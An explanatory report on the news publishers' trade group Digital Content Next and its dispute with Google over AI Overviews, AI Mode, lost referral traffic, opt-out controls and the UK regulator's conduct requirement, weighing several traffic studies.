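# Digital Content Next on Google's AI Overviews, lost search traffic and the search antitrust remedies

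## Who Digital Content Next is and how AI answers affect its members' income

Digital Content Next (DCN) is a US trade association of news and entertainment publishers. It argues that Google now answers searchers' questions with material from DCN members' articles, and that these answers take away visits the members depend on. The dispute concerns two products. AI Overviews, launched in the US in May 2024, are AI-written summaries that appear above the ordinary search results. AI Mode is a conversational version of Google Search in which the AI's answer replaces most of the results page. In its June 2026 post *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*, Google reported more than 2.5 billion monthly users for AI Overviews and more than one billion for AI Mode.

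Digital Content Next (DCN) is a nonprofit, according to *An online vanguard*, WashU's profile of its chief executive, Jason Kint. Under its *Membership Overview*, a member's principal business must be original content by a dedicated professional staff, and the member must sell that content through advertising, subscriptions or sponsorship. A platform that relies on its users' posts would not qualify. DCN compiles revenue benchmarks for its members, runs research and events, and develops policy positions with other trade groups.

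Sources disagree on how many members DCN has. Kint (2025), in *Testimony of Jason Kint*, told a Senate antitrust subcommittee in April 2025 that DCN had "more than 60 media companies and thousands of brands", among them The New York Times, The Wall Street Journal, Fox News, Paramount and Major League Baseball. That August, Digiday's *Google AI Overviews linked to 25% drop in publisher referral traffic* put the number at about 40. Neither source explains the gap. The higher figure may be a stock phrase, since Kint (2023) used the same words in an earlier *Testimony of Jason Kint*. DCN's traffic survey drew on 19 companies, which would be nearly half of a membership of 40 but less than a third of one of 60.

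Kint ran digital media businesses for twenty years before he began lobbying for them. DCN also has a commercial stake in online advertising, since its staff page lists TRUSTX, an advertising marketplace, as a wholly owned subsidiary. DCN's dispute with Google predates AI Overviews. Kint's 2025 testimony was mostly about advertising technology, where Google supplies the most popular software for publishers selling ads and for advertisers buying them. DCN's members therefore depend on Google both to find readers and to earn money from them.

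### From a search to a sale

AI answers disturb an arrangement that has run for decades. In its guide to how Search works, Google divides its part of the arrangement into crawling, indexing and serving.

Google first crawls the web with a program called Googlebot, which finds pages by following links from pages it has already found, or from a list that the site submits, and downloads their text, images and video. A publisher can keep Googlebot out with robots.txt, a file of instructions for crawlers. Google's systems then analyse each page, group it with near-duplicates, choose one version to represent the group and store the information in a very large database called the index. When somebody types a query, Google searches the index for matching pages, ranks them and shows a list of links, usually with a few lines of text from each page, called a snippet.

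Google does not accept payment to crawl a site more often or rank it higher, and it ordinarily doesn't pay the publisher either. Publishers benefit from the visitors who click through from Google. Advertisers pay for the ads shown around the article, and some visitors read a second article, register for a newsletter or eventually subscribe. In an article on how audiences find content, Digital Content Next says that more visibility generally used to bring more visits and therefore money.

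The exchange of content for search traffic was a custom with no contract behind it, and it lasted because both sides benefited. Penske, the owner of Rolling Stone and Variety, sued Google over AI Overviews, but the case was dismissed at an early stage, as Schwartz (2026) reported in October in *Google AI Overview Lawsuit Dismissed*. Penske had failed to show any formal agreement under which Google would send traffic in return for content.

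### Where the AI answer enters

AI Overviews change the serving stage of search, after the searcher has typed a query and before any click. Crawling and indexing stay much as they were.

Google's guide to AI features for site owners uses the example query "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds". The AI model first generates several related searches, such as "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals", a step Google calls query fan-out. Google's ranking systems then fetch relevant pages from the index for these searches. The software reviews the information on those pages, writes one answer from it, and adds links to pages that support the answer. Fetching pages when someone asks a question and using them to write the answer is called grounding, or retrieval-augmented generation.

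Training happens before anyone asks about the lawn. It adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine what text the model produces, using a vast body of writing that might include years of gardening columns. A model trained on those columns can write a passable sentence about dandelions without fetching any of them. Its training can't cover a herbicide that came on the market last week, so it needs grounding to answer questions about that product. In the same guide, Google acknowledges both uses, stating that its Search models use crawlable content "to learn patterns" and to give grounded responses.

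The two uses affect publishers differently. Grounding produces a visible link that a reader may click, while training leaves no visible trace, and deleting the column afterwards does not undo what the model learned from it. DCN's own writing tends not to distinguish the two. In *Facts*, a 14 August post on DCN's website, Kint (2025) complains that Google trains its AI on publishers' content and then replaces that content with summaries. But publishers lose clicks because of the answer on the results page, whether its information came from grounding or training.

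The searcher with the weedy lawn now sees a set of instructions at the top of the page. If the instructions are enough, the search ends without a visit to any outside website, which the industry calls a zero-click search. If not, the searcher can follow a link in the answer or scroll down to the ordinary results. The publisher supplied the material either way, but it earns something only if the searcher visits its site.

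Even then, the visit may go to another site. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending queries through US Google Search in March and April 2026 and recorded 7,583 AI Overviews. The median overview cited eight pages. Nearly 30% of the cited domains did not appear on the first page of ordinary results for the same query. A gardening magazine at the top of the rankings can therefore appear below an answer that cites other sites.

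Exposure also depends heavily on what people ask. Xu and colleagues saw an AI Overview on 13.7% of all their queries, but on 64.7% of those phrased as questions and 84.3% of those beginning with "how". The rate was 46.1% for hobbies and leisure and 7.5% for politics. More than half of the sample concerned sport, so the overall rate is not a reliable estimate for Google Search as a whole. The differences between topics suggest that a publisher of recipes or repair guides is more exposed than one that mainly covers Congress. Kint concedes that DCN's members regard breaking news as "still somewhat protected". But that protection is uneven, and on the day of the Artemis II launch, one of the busiest days in the study, 32.1% of queries brought up an AI Overview.

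DCN's central claim is that Google's AI results "don't just excerpt; they replace". A conventional snippet for the lawn query might show two lines of an article and stop before the instructions, so a reader who wanted them had to click. An AI Overview can give the instructions, assembled from several articles. The contrast is real but less sharp than Kint suggests. Google's featured snippets, which lift a short answer from one page to the top of the results, already gave some searchers what they needed without a click, and Kint's own post lists them among the earlier products that weakened publishers. Unlike featured snippets, AI Overviews can combine sources and answer questions that no single extract would settle.

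Google says the same design sends readers on to other sites. *AI features and your website* calls AI Overviews a "jumping off point" for exploring links, and in its June 2026 post Google said it had added more links inside the answers, along with previews of the sites behind them. Both descriptions can be true of different searches, and how often each applies has to be measured. Someone comparing herbicides may well click through to a site, but someone who wanted to know when to spray probably won't.

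### What a lost visit costs

Advertising supplies 78% of DCN members' digital revenue, according to Kint. This is why the association treats traffic and income as nearly the same thing.

Suppose that Google Search brings a publisher 25% of its visits. The share is an assumption, chosen for easy arithmetic. Suppose also that visits from Google fall by 10%, the median year-on-year decline in DCN's 2025 survey. The publisher then loses a tenth of a quarter of its audience, or 2.5% of all visits. If advertising income moves in step with visits, the loss of digital revenue is

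0.78 × 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.0195,

or about 2%. A company with $100 million in digital revenue would lose $1.95 million. The result scales directly with the assumed search share: at 50% of visits the loss would be 3.9%, and at 10% it would be about 0.8%.

The loss could be worse than the 2% in the example, which leaves out subscriptions. If that other 22% of digital revenue also fell in line with visits, the total loss would be 2.5%, though it would come slowly, because existing subscribers keep paying while fewer new ones sign up. The effect on profit would also be larger. A newsroom costs about the same to run however many people read the lawn article, so a company with fixed costs and a 10% margin would lose about a fifth of its profit if its revenue fell by 2%. A further decline the next year would add to the first.

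Other omissions tend to make the sum overstate the loss. A visitor who arrives from Google, reads one page and leaves sees fewer advertisements than a regular reader who opens five, so losing that visit costs a publisher less than losing an average one. Google maintains that AI answers send "higher-quality clicks", which Kint disputes. If Google is right, advertising income would fall by less than visits do. Some publishers also earn licensing fees from AI companies, which the sum leaves out. The 78% figure is for the membership as a whole, and a member that earns most of its income from subscriptions would need a different calculation. The sum also takes the 10% decline as given and does not show how much of it AI Overviews caused.

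Independent evidence supports the premise that the pages behind AI answers often depend on advertising. Xu and colleagues found display ads on at least 50.6% of the pages that AI Overviews cited. The true share is probably higher, because they counted pages on social and video platforms as having no ads without inspecting them. The observed rate was below 30% in health, law and travel, but many sites in those fields charge for subscriptions or sell directly to visitors, so they also need the traffic. Google, by contrast, can still show its own sponsored results on the same page as an AI Overview, and in 39 cases in the study they appeared above it. Such ads were rare in this sample, which contained few shopping queries.

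### DCN's four demands

Kint closed the August 2025 post with four demands, each aimed at a different point in the chain from page to payment.

DCN wanted Google to disclose auditable click-through rates for AI Overviews, broken down by type of query, category of content and geography. A click-through rate is the share of a link's appearances that lead to a click. At the time, publishers could see their total traffic from Google falling but could not isolate what happened when an AI Overview appeared. Google has since provided some of this data. *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that on 1 December 2026 Google began showing site owners their clicks and click-through rates from AI Overviews and AI Mode in Search Console, its reporting tool for websites. The data group queries into themes, and Google withholds individual queries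 on privacy grounds.

That helps a publisher study its own site, but it is not an audit. Google announced alongside it that half of the sites that appear daily in its AI features get a higher click-through rate there than from Search overall. Outsiders cannot check this figure. The rate also doesn't measure the number of visits, so a site with a higher rate can still get fewer readers if Google shows its links less often.

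DCN wanted a "real opt-out" from grounding and display, so that publishers could keep their content out of AI answers without losing their place in the ordinary search results. Google began testing a switch for this purpose in the UK in June 2026, and Schwartz (2026), in *Google Search Console AI performance reports and Search generative AI control*, reported its worldwide rollout at the end of August.

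Kint argued that a market for content already existed. OpenAI and Amazon had signed licensing deals with publishers including News Corp, The Guardian and The Atlantic, so Google could do the same. *Google Tests Paying Publishers For AI Answers Via Search Console* (Southern, 2026) describes a Google pilot that pays publishers when their content contributes to answers in AI Overviews, AI Mode and Gemini, Google's AI assistant. Payment by contribution suits grounding, where the system fetches identifiable pages for each answer. It is much harder to apply to training, where one article among millions of documents leaves no separate trace that a publisher could bill for.

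DCN also asked regulators to treat AI Overviews and AI Mode as part of Google's search monopoly. Kint was writing while a federal judge, Amit Mehta, was deciding what Google must change after losing the government's search antitrust case. If AI answers are a separate product, Google can set its terms for them much as any new entrant would. If they are part of Search, Google is using its position, which Kint puts at more than 95% of the mobile search market, to favour its own answers over the sites it ranks, and a court or regulator has grounds to intervene. The demand also matters for licence prices, because a publisher can turn down a poor offer from a small AI company and lose little, but turning down Google could also mean losing search traffic.

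## What DCN's traffic survey found and how it compares with other measurements

DCN ran its survey in mid-2025, before Google gave publishers separate figures for AI answers, so it compared total visits from Google Search with those in the same weeks a year earlier. Nineteen companies supplied figures for eight weeks in May and June. According to Digiday, twelve of them were news brands.

In *Google's push to AI hurts publisher traffic*, the August post that also contains DCN's four demands, Kint (2025) reported a median change of -10%. News brands were down 7% and non-news brands 14%. The largest weekly falls were 16% for news brands, in the week beginning 25 May, and 17% for non-news brands, in the week beginning 22 June. Declines outnumbered gains by two to one.

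The 10% figure is a median, the middle result when the companies are ranked, so it counts every company equally regardless of size. The share of visits that the 19 companies lost in total could be higher or lower, depending on how the largest ones fared. With only seven non-news companies, their median in any week is the result for the company ranked fourth.

Two misreadings of the survey have circulated. The 10% fall is relative to the previous year, and the eight weeks are only the period DCN measured. Kint's phrase "down 10% over just eight weeks", the last part of which Xu and colleagues repeated, could be read as saying that a tenth of the traffic vanished in two months. The other misreading is the "25% drop" in Digiday's headline. Most of the companies reported losses between 1% and 25%, so 25% is the upper end of a range. In the revenue example above, a 25% fall in search visits would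 cost a publisher nearly 5% of its digital revenue instead of 2%.

### Whether AI Overviews caused the decline

Kint told Digiday that AI Overviews directly caused the losses, partly because many of the publishers had said so in their responses. Those publishers know their own traffic well, but in 2025 they couldn't tell any better than DCN which searches had shown an overview. Companies that were losing visits also had more reason to answer the survey. DCN has released the full report only to members, and the companies are anonymous, as *UK and US publishers say Google AI is harming website traffic* (Tobitt, 2025) noted, so outsiders can't check whether one or two unusual cases moved the result.

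The baseline also complicates the comparison, because most of the 2024 weeks came after Google launched AI Overviews across the US on 15 May 2024. The survey therefore compares the feature's first weeks with its second year, rather than search before and after the launch. By the second year, Google had also begun to roll out AI Mode. If overviews were already reducing publishers' visits in June 2024, the 10% figure doesn't include that loss.

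DCN also had no comparison group, such as a set of searches or sites that AI Overviews did not reach. Without one, a change in Google's ranking or a quieter news year would look the same as a loss to AI answers. The coming presidential election may have raised US interest in news in mid-2024, but that would not explain why non-news brands lost twice as much as news brands. This gap is probably the survey's best evidence for DCN's interpretation, because Overviews appear far more often in searches about hobbies and leisure than in those about politics. Press Gazette reported a similar pattern in a study of publishers worldwide, where sites specialising in lifestyle or utility content, such as weather and TV guides, were more likely to have lost traffic.

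DCN does not appear to have published another traffic survey in 2026, and its later evidence concerns advertising. In *DCN Perspective on EC Investigation into Google's AI Overviews* (2025), DCN said that its revenue report for the third quarter of 2025 showed significant falls in desktop display and video impressions (the number of times ads were shown), while prices rose. DCN gave no percentages. Fewer visits from Google would produce this combination, but so would fewer visits from elsewhere, fewer ads per page, or a shift of readers from desktop computers to phones. The report supports the claim that members' revenue was weak because they had fewer ad impressions to sell, but not that AI Overviews were the reason.

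### What searchers do when an overview appears

Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) at the Pew Research Center studied searchers instead of sites. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, they recorded the browsing of 900 US adults throughout March 2025, which included 91,121 visits to Google results pages. People clicked a search result on 15% of the pages without an AI Overview and on 8% of the pages with one. They clicked a source cited in the overview on about 1% of the pages that had one. They ended their browsing session on 26% of the pages with an overview and on 16% of those without.

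Kint cites Pew's findings as confirmation of DCN's data, and they support the mechanism. But Google chooses which searches get an overview, and these may be searches that would have ended without a click anyway. Somebody who asks how many ounces are in a pound rarely needs to visit a website. Chapekis and colleagues adjusted for each person's habits and for the length and grammar of the query, and people were still less likely to click when there was an overview. By the coefficients in their model, an overview was associated with about 50% lower odds of a click on a one-word query and about 37% lower odds on a five-word query containing a noun and a verb. They did not adjust for topic or for what the searcher wanted, and they make no causal claim. They also retrieved the results pages in April, so some pages may have differed from what people saw in March.

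An experiment can remove most of this doubt. For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 Americans in January 2026 and had them install a browser extension for two weeks. The extension randomly assigned participants to three groups. It left Google unchanged for 396, hid every AI Overview from 374 and moved the other results up to fill the space, and sent 295 to AI Mode.

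About 42% of searches triggered an overview. On those searches, people averaged 0.61 clicks per search to outside websites when the extension hid the overview and 0.38 when it did not, a reduction of 38%. The share of searches with no such click rose from 54% to 72%. When Google had no overview to show, the two groups behaved almost identically, which suggests that the overview caused the drop in clicks. Clicks on sponsored links did not change, and people did not search more often to make up for the lost visits. PPC Land reported that the reduction in clicks was slightly larger in the June 2026 revision, at 39.8%.

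Nearly all of the loss came from overviews at the top of the page. For overviews lower down, people clicked 0.68 times per search with the overview and 0.69 times without it. Agarwal and Sen did not randomise the position, so the searches with overviews at the top may have differed from the others. People in the AI Mode group clicked 0.36 times per search, compared with 0.52 for people using Google as normal. But many participants in the AI Mode group dropped out or got around the extension, so Agarwal and Sen treat the result as exploratory.

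The 38% can't be set beside DCN's 10%, because it applies only to searches that trigger an overview. A publisher's total depends on all searches. Multiplying the 42% of searches affected by the 0.24 clicks lost on each (the unrounded difference) gives about 0.10 lost clicks per search. The group without overviews made 0.64 clicks per search overall, so the reduction in total clicks is

0.10 / 0.64 ≈ 16%.

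This is the experimental figure closest to a publisher's referral traffic, but it covers all kinds of websites and only desktop users of one browser. It also compares search with and without AI Overviews, whereas DCN compared two periods that both had them.

### The Wikipedia comparison

*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compares English Wikipedia articles with the same articles in other languages, which had few readers exposed to AI Overviews. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the US, where Google launched AI Overviews in May 2024. Readers of the German and French editions are mostly in countries that did not get them by default until 2025.

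They matched 499,927 English articles with their German versions and counted visits from search engines between December 2023 and December 2024. The average English article received 4,222 such visits a month before the launch and 3,559 afterwards, a drop of 15.7%. A simple before-and-after study would have stopped there and blamed the whole drop on AI Overviews. But visits to the German versions also fell, from 624 to 557, or 10.8%. Dividing the share of visits that English kept by the share that German kept gives

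0.8430 / 0.8916 = 0.9455,

a relative fall of 5.45%. About two-thirds of the original drop would have happened anyway, if English traffic would otherwise have followed German. The method is called difference-in-differences. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimated it with the model

E[R] = exp(α + δ + β × English × Post),

where R is an article's monthly search visits, α is the usual popularity of that article in that language, δ is whatever affected both languages in a given month, and English × Post equals one only for English articles from May 2024 onwards. The estimate of β was −0.0561, and exp(−0.0561) − 1 is again about −5.45%. The French comparison, with 530,873 articles, gave −4.82%.

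The result depends on traffic in the different languages moving in parallel had there been no AI Overviews. A placebo test using March 2024 as the launch date found no significant effect, which gives this assumption some support, but the researchers had only five months of earlier data. If something else had discouraged Americans from searching for Wikipedia in mid-2024, such as a faster move to chatbots, the method would have counted it as an effect of AI Overviews. Xu and colleagues cite an earlier version of the paper with an estimated effect of about 15%, three times the current estimate.

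The 5% is an average that includes many people who never saw an overview. If only American readers had been exposed, the fall among them would have been 5.45 / 0.40, or nearly 14%, which is close to the 16% from the experiment. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, since Google extended AI Overviews to other countries later in 2024. Wikipedia is also unusual because overviews can easily replace the sort of facts it contains, yet it is among the sources AI answers cite most often, so a newspaper's losses could be larger or smaller.

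### Chartbeat's traffic figures

The largest declines appear in data from Chartbeat, whose software counts readers on publishers' sites. The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism obtained Chartbeat's data for more than 2,500 news sites. The University of Oxford's *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%* reports that these sites' traffic from Google Search fell 33% worldwide between November 2024 and November 2025. Inflow Network's *Google AI Mode and the end of SEO*, a secondary source, puts the US decline at 38%.

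These numbers are three or four times DCN's, but the periods and the publishers differ. Chartbeat's year ended five months after DCN's survey, and its sample includes many small sites, whose search traffic has fallen most. Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) reports Chartbeat data showing that search referrals fell over two years by 60% for small publishers, 47% for medium-sized ones and 22% for large ones. Search Engine Land's *Small publisher search traffic fell 60% over two years* defines large publishers as those with more than 100,000 pageviews a day, and most of DCN's national brands presumably exceed that. A fall of 22% over two years is about 12% a year, so DCN's 10% looks ordinary for publishers of that size.

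The decline has since steepened. Google referrals to hundreds of publishers fell 40% between July 2025 and July 2026, twice as steep a fall as in the previous year, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%*. Southern (2026) reported this Chartbeat figure in September, in *Google Search Decline Steepened To 40% YoY For Publishers*. Individual companies report similar losses. For example, Ziff Davis, a large publisher, said its organic Google referrals fell about 37%, as Southern (2026) reported in November, in *Ziff Davis Says Organic Google Referrals Fell About 37%*.

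Chartbeat also publishes search's share of all pageviews, which is easy to confuse with the number of visits. Rijo (2026), in *Search drops to 12% of North American publisher pageviews, Chartbeat finds*, reported that this share fell from 21% to 12% in North America between the third quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026. It fell in nine of the ten regions Chartbeat tracks, with Africa the exception. Southern (2026), in *Search Share Fell To 12% For North American Publishers*, cautioned that a lower share does not necessarily mean fewer visits from search, because visits from elsewhere may have grown. However, Chartbeat describes total traffic in its network as steady, and with a steady total, a fall from 21% to 12% means about 43% fewer pageviews from search, which is close to the 40%.

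A steady total complicates DCN's argument about money. If direct visits and visits from links shared in private messages replaced the lost search visits, as Chartbeat's data suggest they did across its network, publishers as a group did not lose pageviews on which to sell advertising. Individual publishers may still have lost many, and DCN's report of falling impressions suggests some of its members did.

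By contrast, Chartbeat data showed little change in Google's contribution to news sites as recently as August 2025, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Traffic From Google To Publishers Stable Over Years* (2025). The analysis measured Google's share of traffic at 565 US and UK sites and included Google Discover, a feed of recommended articles on phones, according to Briefly's *Traffic From Google To Publishers Stable Over Years*. Visits from Discover can offset a loss from Search in a combined total. They no longer offset much, as Discover traffic was itself down 21% in the Reuters Institute's data.

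### How much of the fall AI Overviews explain

If search visits fell by about 20% in the year to July 2025 and by 40% in the next, publishers lost about 52% of their mid-2024 visits (1 − 0.80 × 0.60). The reduction attributed to AI Overviews in the experiment was about 16%. The two numbers come from different sites and devices, and AI Overviews have probably become more common since January, but the gap is still large. AI Overviews could plausibly account for most of the 22% that large publishers lost over the two years. For other publishers, something else must be contributing. One candidate is AI Mode, which would still fit DCN's broader complaint about Google's AI answers.

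Other possible causes of the decline have nothing to do with AI. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2026) found that direct visits to news sites were already declining before May 2024 while visits from search held steady, and that both fell afterwards. The timing is consistent with an effect of AI Overviews, but Google also made a major change to its ranking systems in August 2024, and the paper's traffic data can't separate the two effects.

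Clarkson-Bennett (2026), in *Habitual Publisher Traffic Is Collapsing*, argues that publishers have been losing their regular audience for some time and that AI is not the root cause. An older decline in direct traffic cannot by itself reduce visits from Google, but a decline in branded searches can. Readers who no longer think of a newspaper also stop typing its name into Google, so the paper loses search visits for a reason other than AI Overviews.

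Zero-click searches were also rising well before 2024. The Blog Herald's *Zero-click Google searches passed two-thirds in early 2026* (2026) cites estimates from SparkToro, a research firm, that put the zero-click share at 49% in 2019, 60.45% in 2024 and 68.01% in the first four months of 2026. If these estimates are accurate, the share rose by a little over two percentage points a year up to 2024 and by nearly four a year afterwards, so AI Overviews may have sped up an existing trend. Large publishers again seem less exposed. Tobitt cites figures from Similarweb, a web analytics company, showing that the zero-click rate for the top 100 publisher sites rose only from 50.5% to 52.7% in the year to mid-2025, while the rate in a much broader dataset rose from 56% to almost 69%.

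Seer Interactive, a marketing agency, found that click-through rates fell 41% between September 2024 and September 2025 even on searches without an AI Overview. Part of this drop may have occurred because the mix of searches without an overview changes as Google adds overviews to more of them. But the drop is still a reason to doubt that AI Overviews caused the entire fall in clicks.

Google disputes that traffic has fallen sharply. In August 2025 Liz Reid, its head of Search, wrote that outside studies "inaccurately suggest dramatic declines in aggregate traffic", and the company said they relied on flawed methods, isolated examples and changes that came before its AI features. The last objection applies poorly to DCN's survey, because nearly all of its baseline period came after AI Overviews launched. Google described total clicks as relatively stable but did not publish the figures, and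 its new click-through data for site owners do not establish whether total clicks have fallen.

Reid also argued that AI answers send publishers "higher-quality clicks". If overviews satisfied casual searchers and only the committed ones clicked through, the remaining visitors should stay longer and be less likely to leave immediately. Agarwal and Sen tested this in their experiment and found no difference in either measure, which suggests that the lost visits were about as valuable as the remaining ones by those measures. They did not measure subscriptions or purchases, which could still differ.

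## Why publishers could not refuse AI use and stay in search, and what changed in 2026

When Kint asked for a "real opt-out" in August 2025, publishers could keep their pages out of AI Overviews only by giving up some or all of their presence in Google's ordinary results. DCN's complaint was accurate then, but it no longer describes Google Search. US publishers, including DCN's members, now have Google's 2026 opt-out, which is meant to let them stay out of AI Overviews without losing that presence.

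### The controls publishers had in 2025

Googlebot collects pages for both ordinary results and AI features, so a publisher can't allow it for one and block it for the other. Blocking Googlebot in robots.txt stops Google from grounding answers in a publisher's articles, but also from reading them for the search index. Google may still list a page's address if it finds links to it on other sites, but without any text from the page. The publisher in the earlier example, which gets 25% of its visits from Google, would risk nearly all of those visits to avoid losing 2.5%.

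A publisher can also remove individual pages from Google's index with a noindex tag. Once Googlebot revisits a page and reads the tag, Google drops the page from its search results and AI answers. The tag doesn't work if the publisher also blocks Googlebot, because the crawler then can't read the tag. This method suits pages that few people find through Google, but publishers aren't worried about those pages.

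Publishers can disallow Google-Extended in robots.txt to keep their content out of training for Google's Gemini models and out of grounding for Gemini products outside Search, without reducing their visibility in search. But Google-Extended never controlled AI Overviews or AI Mode, as Southern (2026) explained in *What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now*. A publisher could disallow it and still find its article summarised at the top of the results page.

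The remaining tools were the snippet controls, which limit how much of a page's text Google may show. In January 2026, Google's *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features* noted that they also apply to AI Overviews. A page with a nosnippet tag stays in the index and can still rank, so Google could argue that publishers could refuse AI answers without leaving Search. But the tag also removes the ordinary snippet, as the marketing agency Digital Applied (2026) noted, leaving little more than a headline and a web address. Publishers say fewer people click on such a listing. That is plausible, since competing results still show searchers what they will find, but the size of the loss is uncertain.

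Partial versions of the tag reduced the trade-off but did not remove it. A publisher could cap the snippet's length, but the same cap applied to the listing and the AI answer. It could also exclude particular passages. A gardening site, for example, might exclude its weedkiller instructions and leave the introduction available for the snippet. This was probably the closest a publisher could come to refusing AI use while keeping a normal listing, but Google could still use the rest of the page in an overview.

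| Control | Ordinary listing | AI Overviews and AI Mode |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking Googlebot | Lost, or reduced to a bare link | Page kept out |
| Noindex tag | Lost | Page kept out |
| Google-Extended | Unchanged | Page still available |
| Nosnippet tag | Kept, without a snippet | Page kept out |
| Search Console opt-out (2026) | Unchanged, according to Google | Page kept out |

### The options Google considered

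Google had discussed finer controls internally. A slide that became public through the US government's search antitrust case asked how granular the controls for publishers should be. It refers to AI Overviews by their earlier name, Search Generative Experience, so it probably predates the May 2024 launch. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Thought On Six Options For Publishers Controlling AI* (2025) lists the options:

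1. Add no controls. Dissatisfied publishers could leave the index.
2. Add no controls, but say publicly that nosnippet limits grounding as well as display. Google was then presenting it as a display control only.
3. Let publishers exclude sections of their content from indexing, training and display.
4. Let publishers keep content out of features that answer the question directly, with no effect on ordinary snippets or ranking.
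5. Let publishers keep content from appearing in the AI feature, while Google still trained on it.
6. Let publishers keep content out of grounding.

Any of the last three options would have given publishers at least part of what DCN later demanded. The slide's labels for the options ranged from "hard red line" to "likely unstable". Nate Hake, who posted the slide on X, took the red line to be a refusal to give publishers a choice. Search Engine Roundtable thought, but was not certain, that Google had picked the second option, marked "likely unstable". That reading fits Google's public conduct, since Google added no separate control and directed site owners to the snippet controls.

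The slide is evidence that Google saw publisher control as a choice about its product, but it doesn't show that the finer options would have been easy to build. In January 2026 Google was still warning that new controls must not break Search or leave people with a "fragmented or confusing experience". It began testing such a control about four months later, so the technical obstacles cannot have been very large.

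### What Britain required

The pressure came from the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator. In October 2025 the CMA designated Google as having "strategic market status" in general search, which allows the CMA to set rules for how Google treats other businesses. On 28 January 2026 it proposed letting publishers withhold their content from Google's AI, and Google responded that it was "exploring" an opt-out. By 18 March Google was "developing" one, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google "Developing" Opt-Out of Generative AI Features in Search* (2026). The CMA imposed its final requirement on 3 June, and Google announced its test the same day.

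Under the CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), Google must let publishers withhold content from both grounding and training, in Search and in products such as Gemini. It may not downrank publishers that do so or display their ordinary results differently. It must also credit sources clearly and report how often people see and click on a publisher's links in AI answers.

The January proposal had not covered training for the AI features in Search. Publishers objected that Google could get around an opt-out from grounding by using their pages for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further for a particular task. Google replied that fine-tuning was unrelated to lost traffic, and that withholding pages from it could make Search worse at judging their relevance. The CMA sided with the publishers and added training, including fine-tuning, to the requirement. The control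 is not retroactive, so Google does not have to remove anything a model has already learned.

Google told the CMA that it could meet this part of the requirement through Google-Extended and did not expect to build another control. A publisher that wants to refuse both grounding and training will therefore probably need two settings in different places. Google's June announcement left this unclear because, as The Keyword observed, it did not address the training opt-outs.

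Publishers did not get everything they asked for. Some wanted separate switches for AI Overviews and AI Mode, fearing that they would have to accept one to stay in the other. The CMA thought more switches would make the choice too complicated. Many also wanted Google to use a separate crawler for AI, so they could see what Google was collecting and why. The Association of Online Publishers pointed out that Microsoft and OpenAI already run separate crawlers. The CMA thought a separate crawler would be about as effective as better controls but more expensive, because it would have to cover the whole web. Googlebot accounted for about half of all web crawling in May 2025, and Google's other crawlers for less than 8%.

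Google may not pay another company to crawl a site that has opted out, but it may still use open-source datasets that contain the site's articles. The CMA reasoned that anybody can use those datasets, so they give Google no special advantage. That makes sense for a competition regulator, but it doesn't help a publisher that wants to keep its work out of AI models altogether.

The requirement protects publishers from any country, but only where Google shows its AI answers to users in the UK. For searches in the US, DCN members can opt out only because Google chose to offer the control worldwide, and the CMA could not stop Google from withdrawing it there. The CMA did prohibit Google from retaliating in other countries against publishers that use the control in the UK.

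The CMA did not name DCN among the respondents in its decision, although some respondents were anonymous. The News Media Alliance, another US publishers' association, took part and argued for several of the stronger measures.

### What the opt-out does

The control is in Search Console's settings. According to PPC Land's *Google gives site owners a toggle to exit AI Overviews*, owners can include or exclude each property, meaning a site or part of a site registered with Google. Properties are included by default. Excluding a property keeps its pages out of AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI Overviews in Discover, and stops Google from using them to ground those answers. 9to5Google reported that the control does not cover the Gemini app.

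Google says it does not use the setting as a ranking signal for its other search results. Opted-out sites stay in the ordinary results and in the Discover feed, but they get no visits from the AI features. In this respect the setting meets DCN's demand for an opt-out from grounding and display.

Google first gave the control to a subset of British site owners. Some US owners reported seeing it during the summer, according to Herdl's *Search generative AI controls rolling out beyond the UK*. On 1 September, *Google Search Console Generative AI Performance Report & AI Control Live* (Schwartz, 2026) reported that everyone had access.

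A publisher can also treat parts of its site differently, because the setting for a smaller property can override the one for the site that contains it, as Schwartz (2026) noted in *Google Search Console Search Generative AI Control Page Adds Top-Level Notice*. A newspaper might withhold its recipes and leave its news available. Google objected that letting publishers choose page by page would mean constant recrawling, but the CMA found no evidence for that and required Google to offer that choice. *The publisher conduct requirement* (2026), the CMA's summary, set a deadline of 3 December 2026 for most of the duties and allowed three more months, until March 2027, for page-level control.

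A site can keep its ranking and still lose visibility, because Google can move things between the ordinary results and the AI features. In July, Southern (2026) reported in *AI Opt-Out May Cost Sites A Google Top Stories Spot* that Google was placing Top Stories, its row of current news articles, inside some AI Overviews. A news site that opts out may lose its place there. The CMA's ban on different treatment may not help, because it applies to results outside the AI features. This matters a good deal to DCN's news members, because breaking news was supposed to be the safer part of search for them.

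### What site owners can now measure

A publisher deciding whether to opt out needs to know how much traffic the AI features currently bring it. When Google launched its AI reports in June, they showed impressions, the number of times a site's links appeared, by page, country, device and date. Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026) listed no clicks, so a site could see how often it appeared in AI answers but not whether anyone had visited as a result.

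Google released its AI click data on 1 December, two days before the CMA's deadline. The first results look less favourable than Google's statement that half of the sites it regularly features do better in AI answers than in Search overall. Southern (2026), in *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR*, reported on a check of ten sites whose combined click-through rate from AI features was less than half that from web search. Wilson-Beales (2026), in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found*, found that Google's statement did not hold for most of the sites checked. Impressions had risen on every site, but click-through rates had fallen on most.

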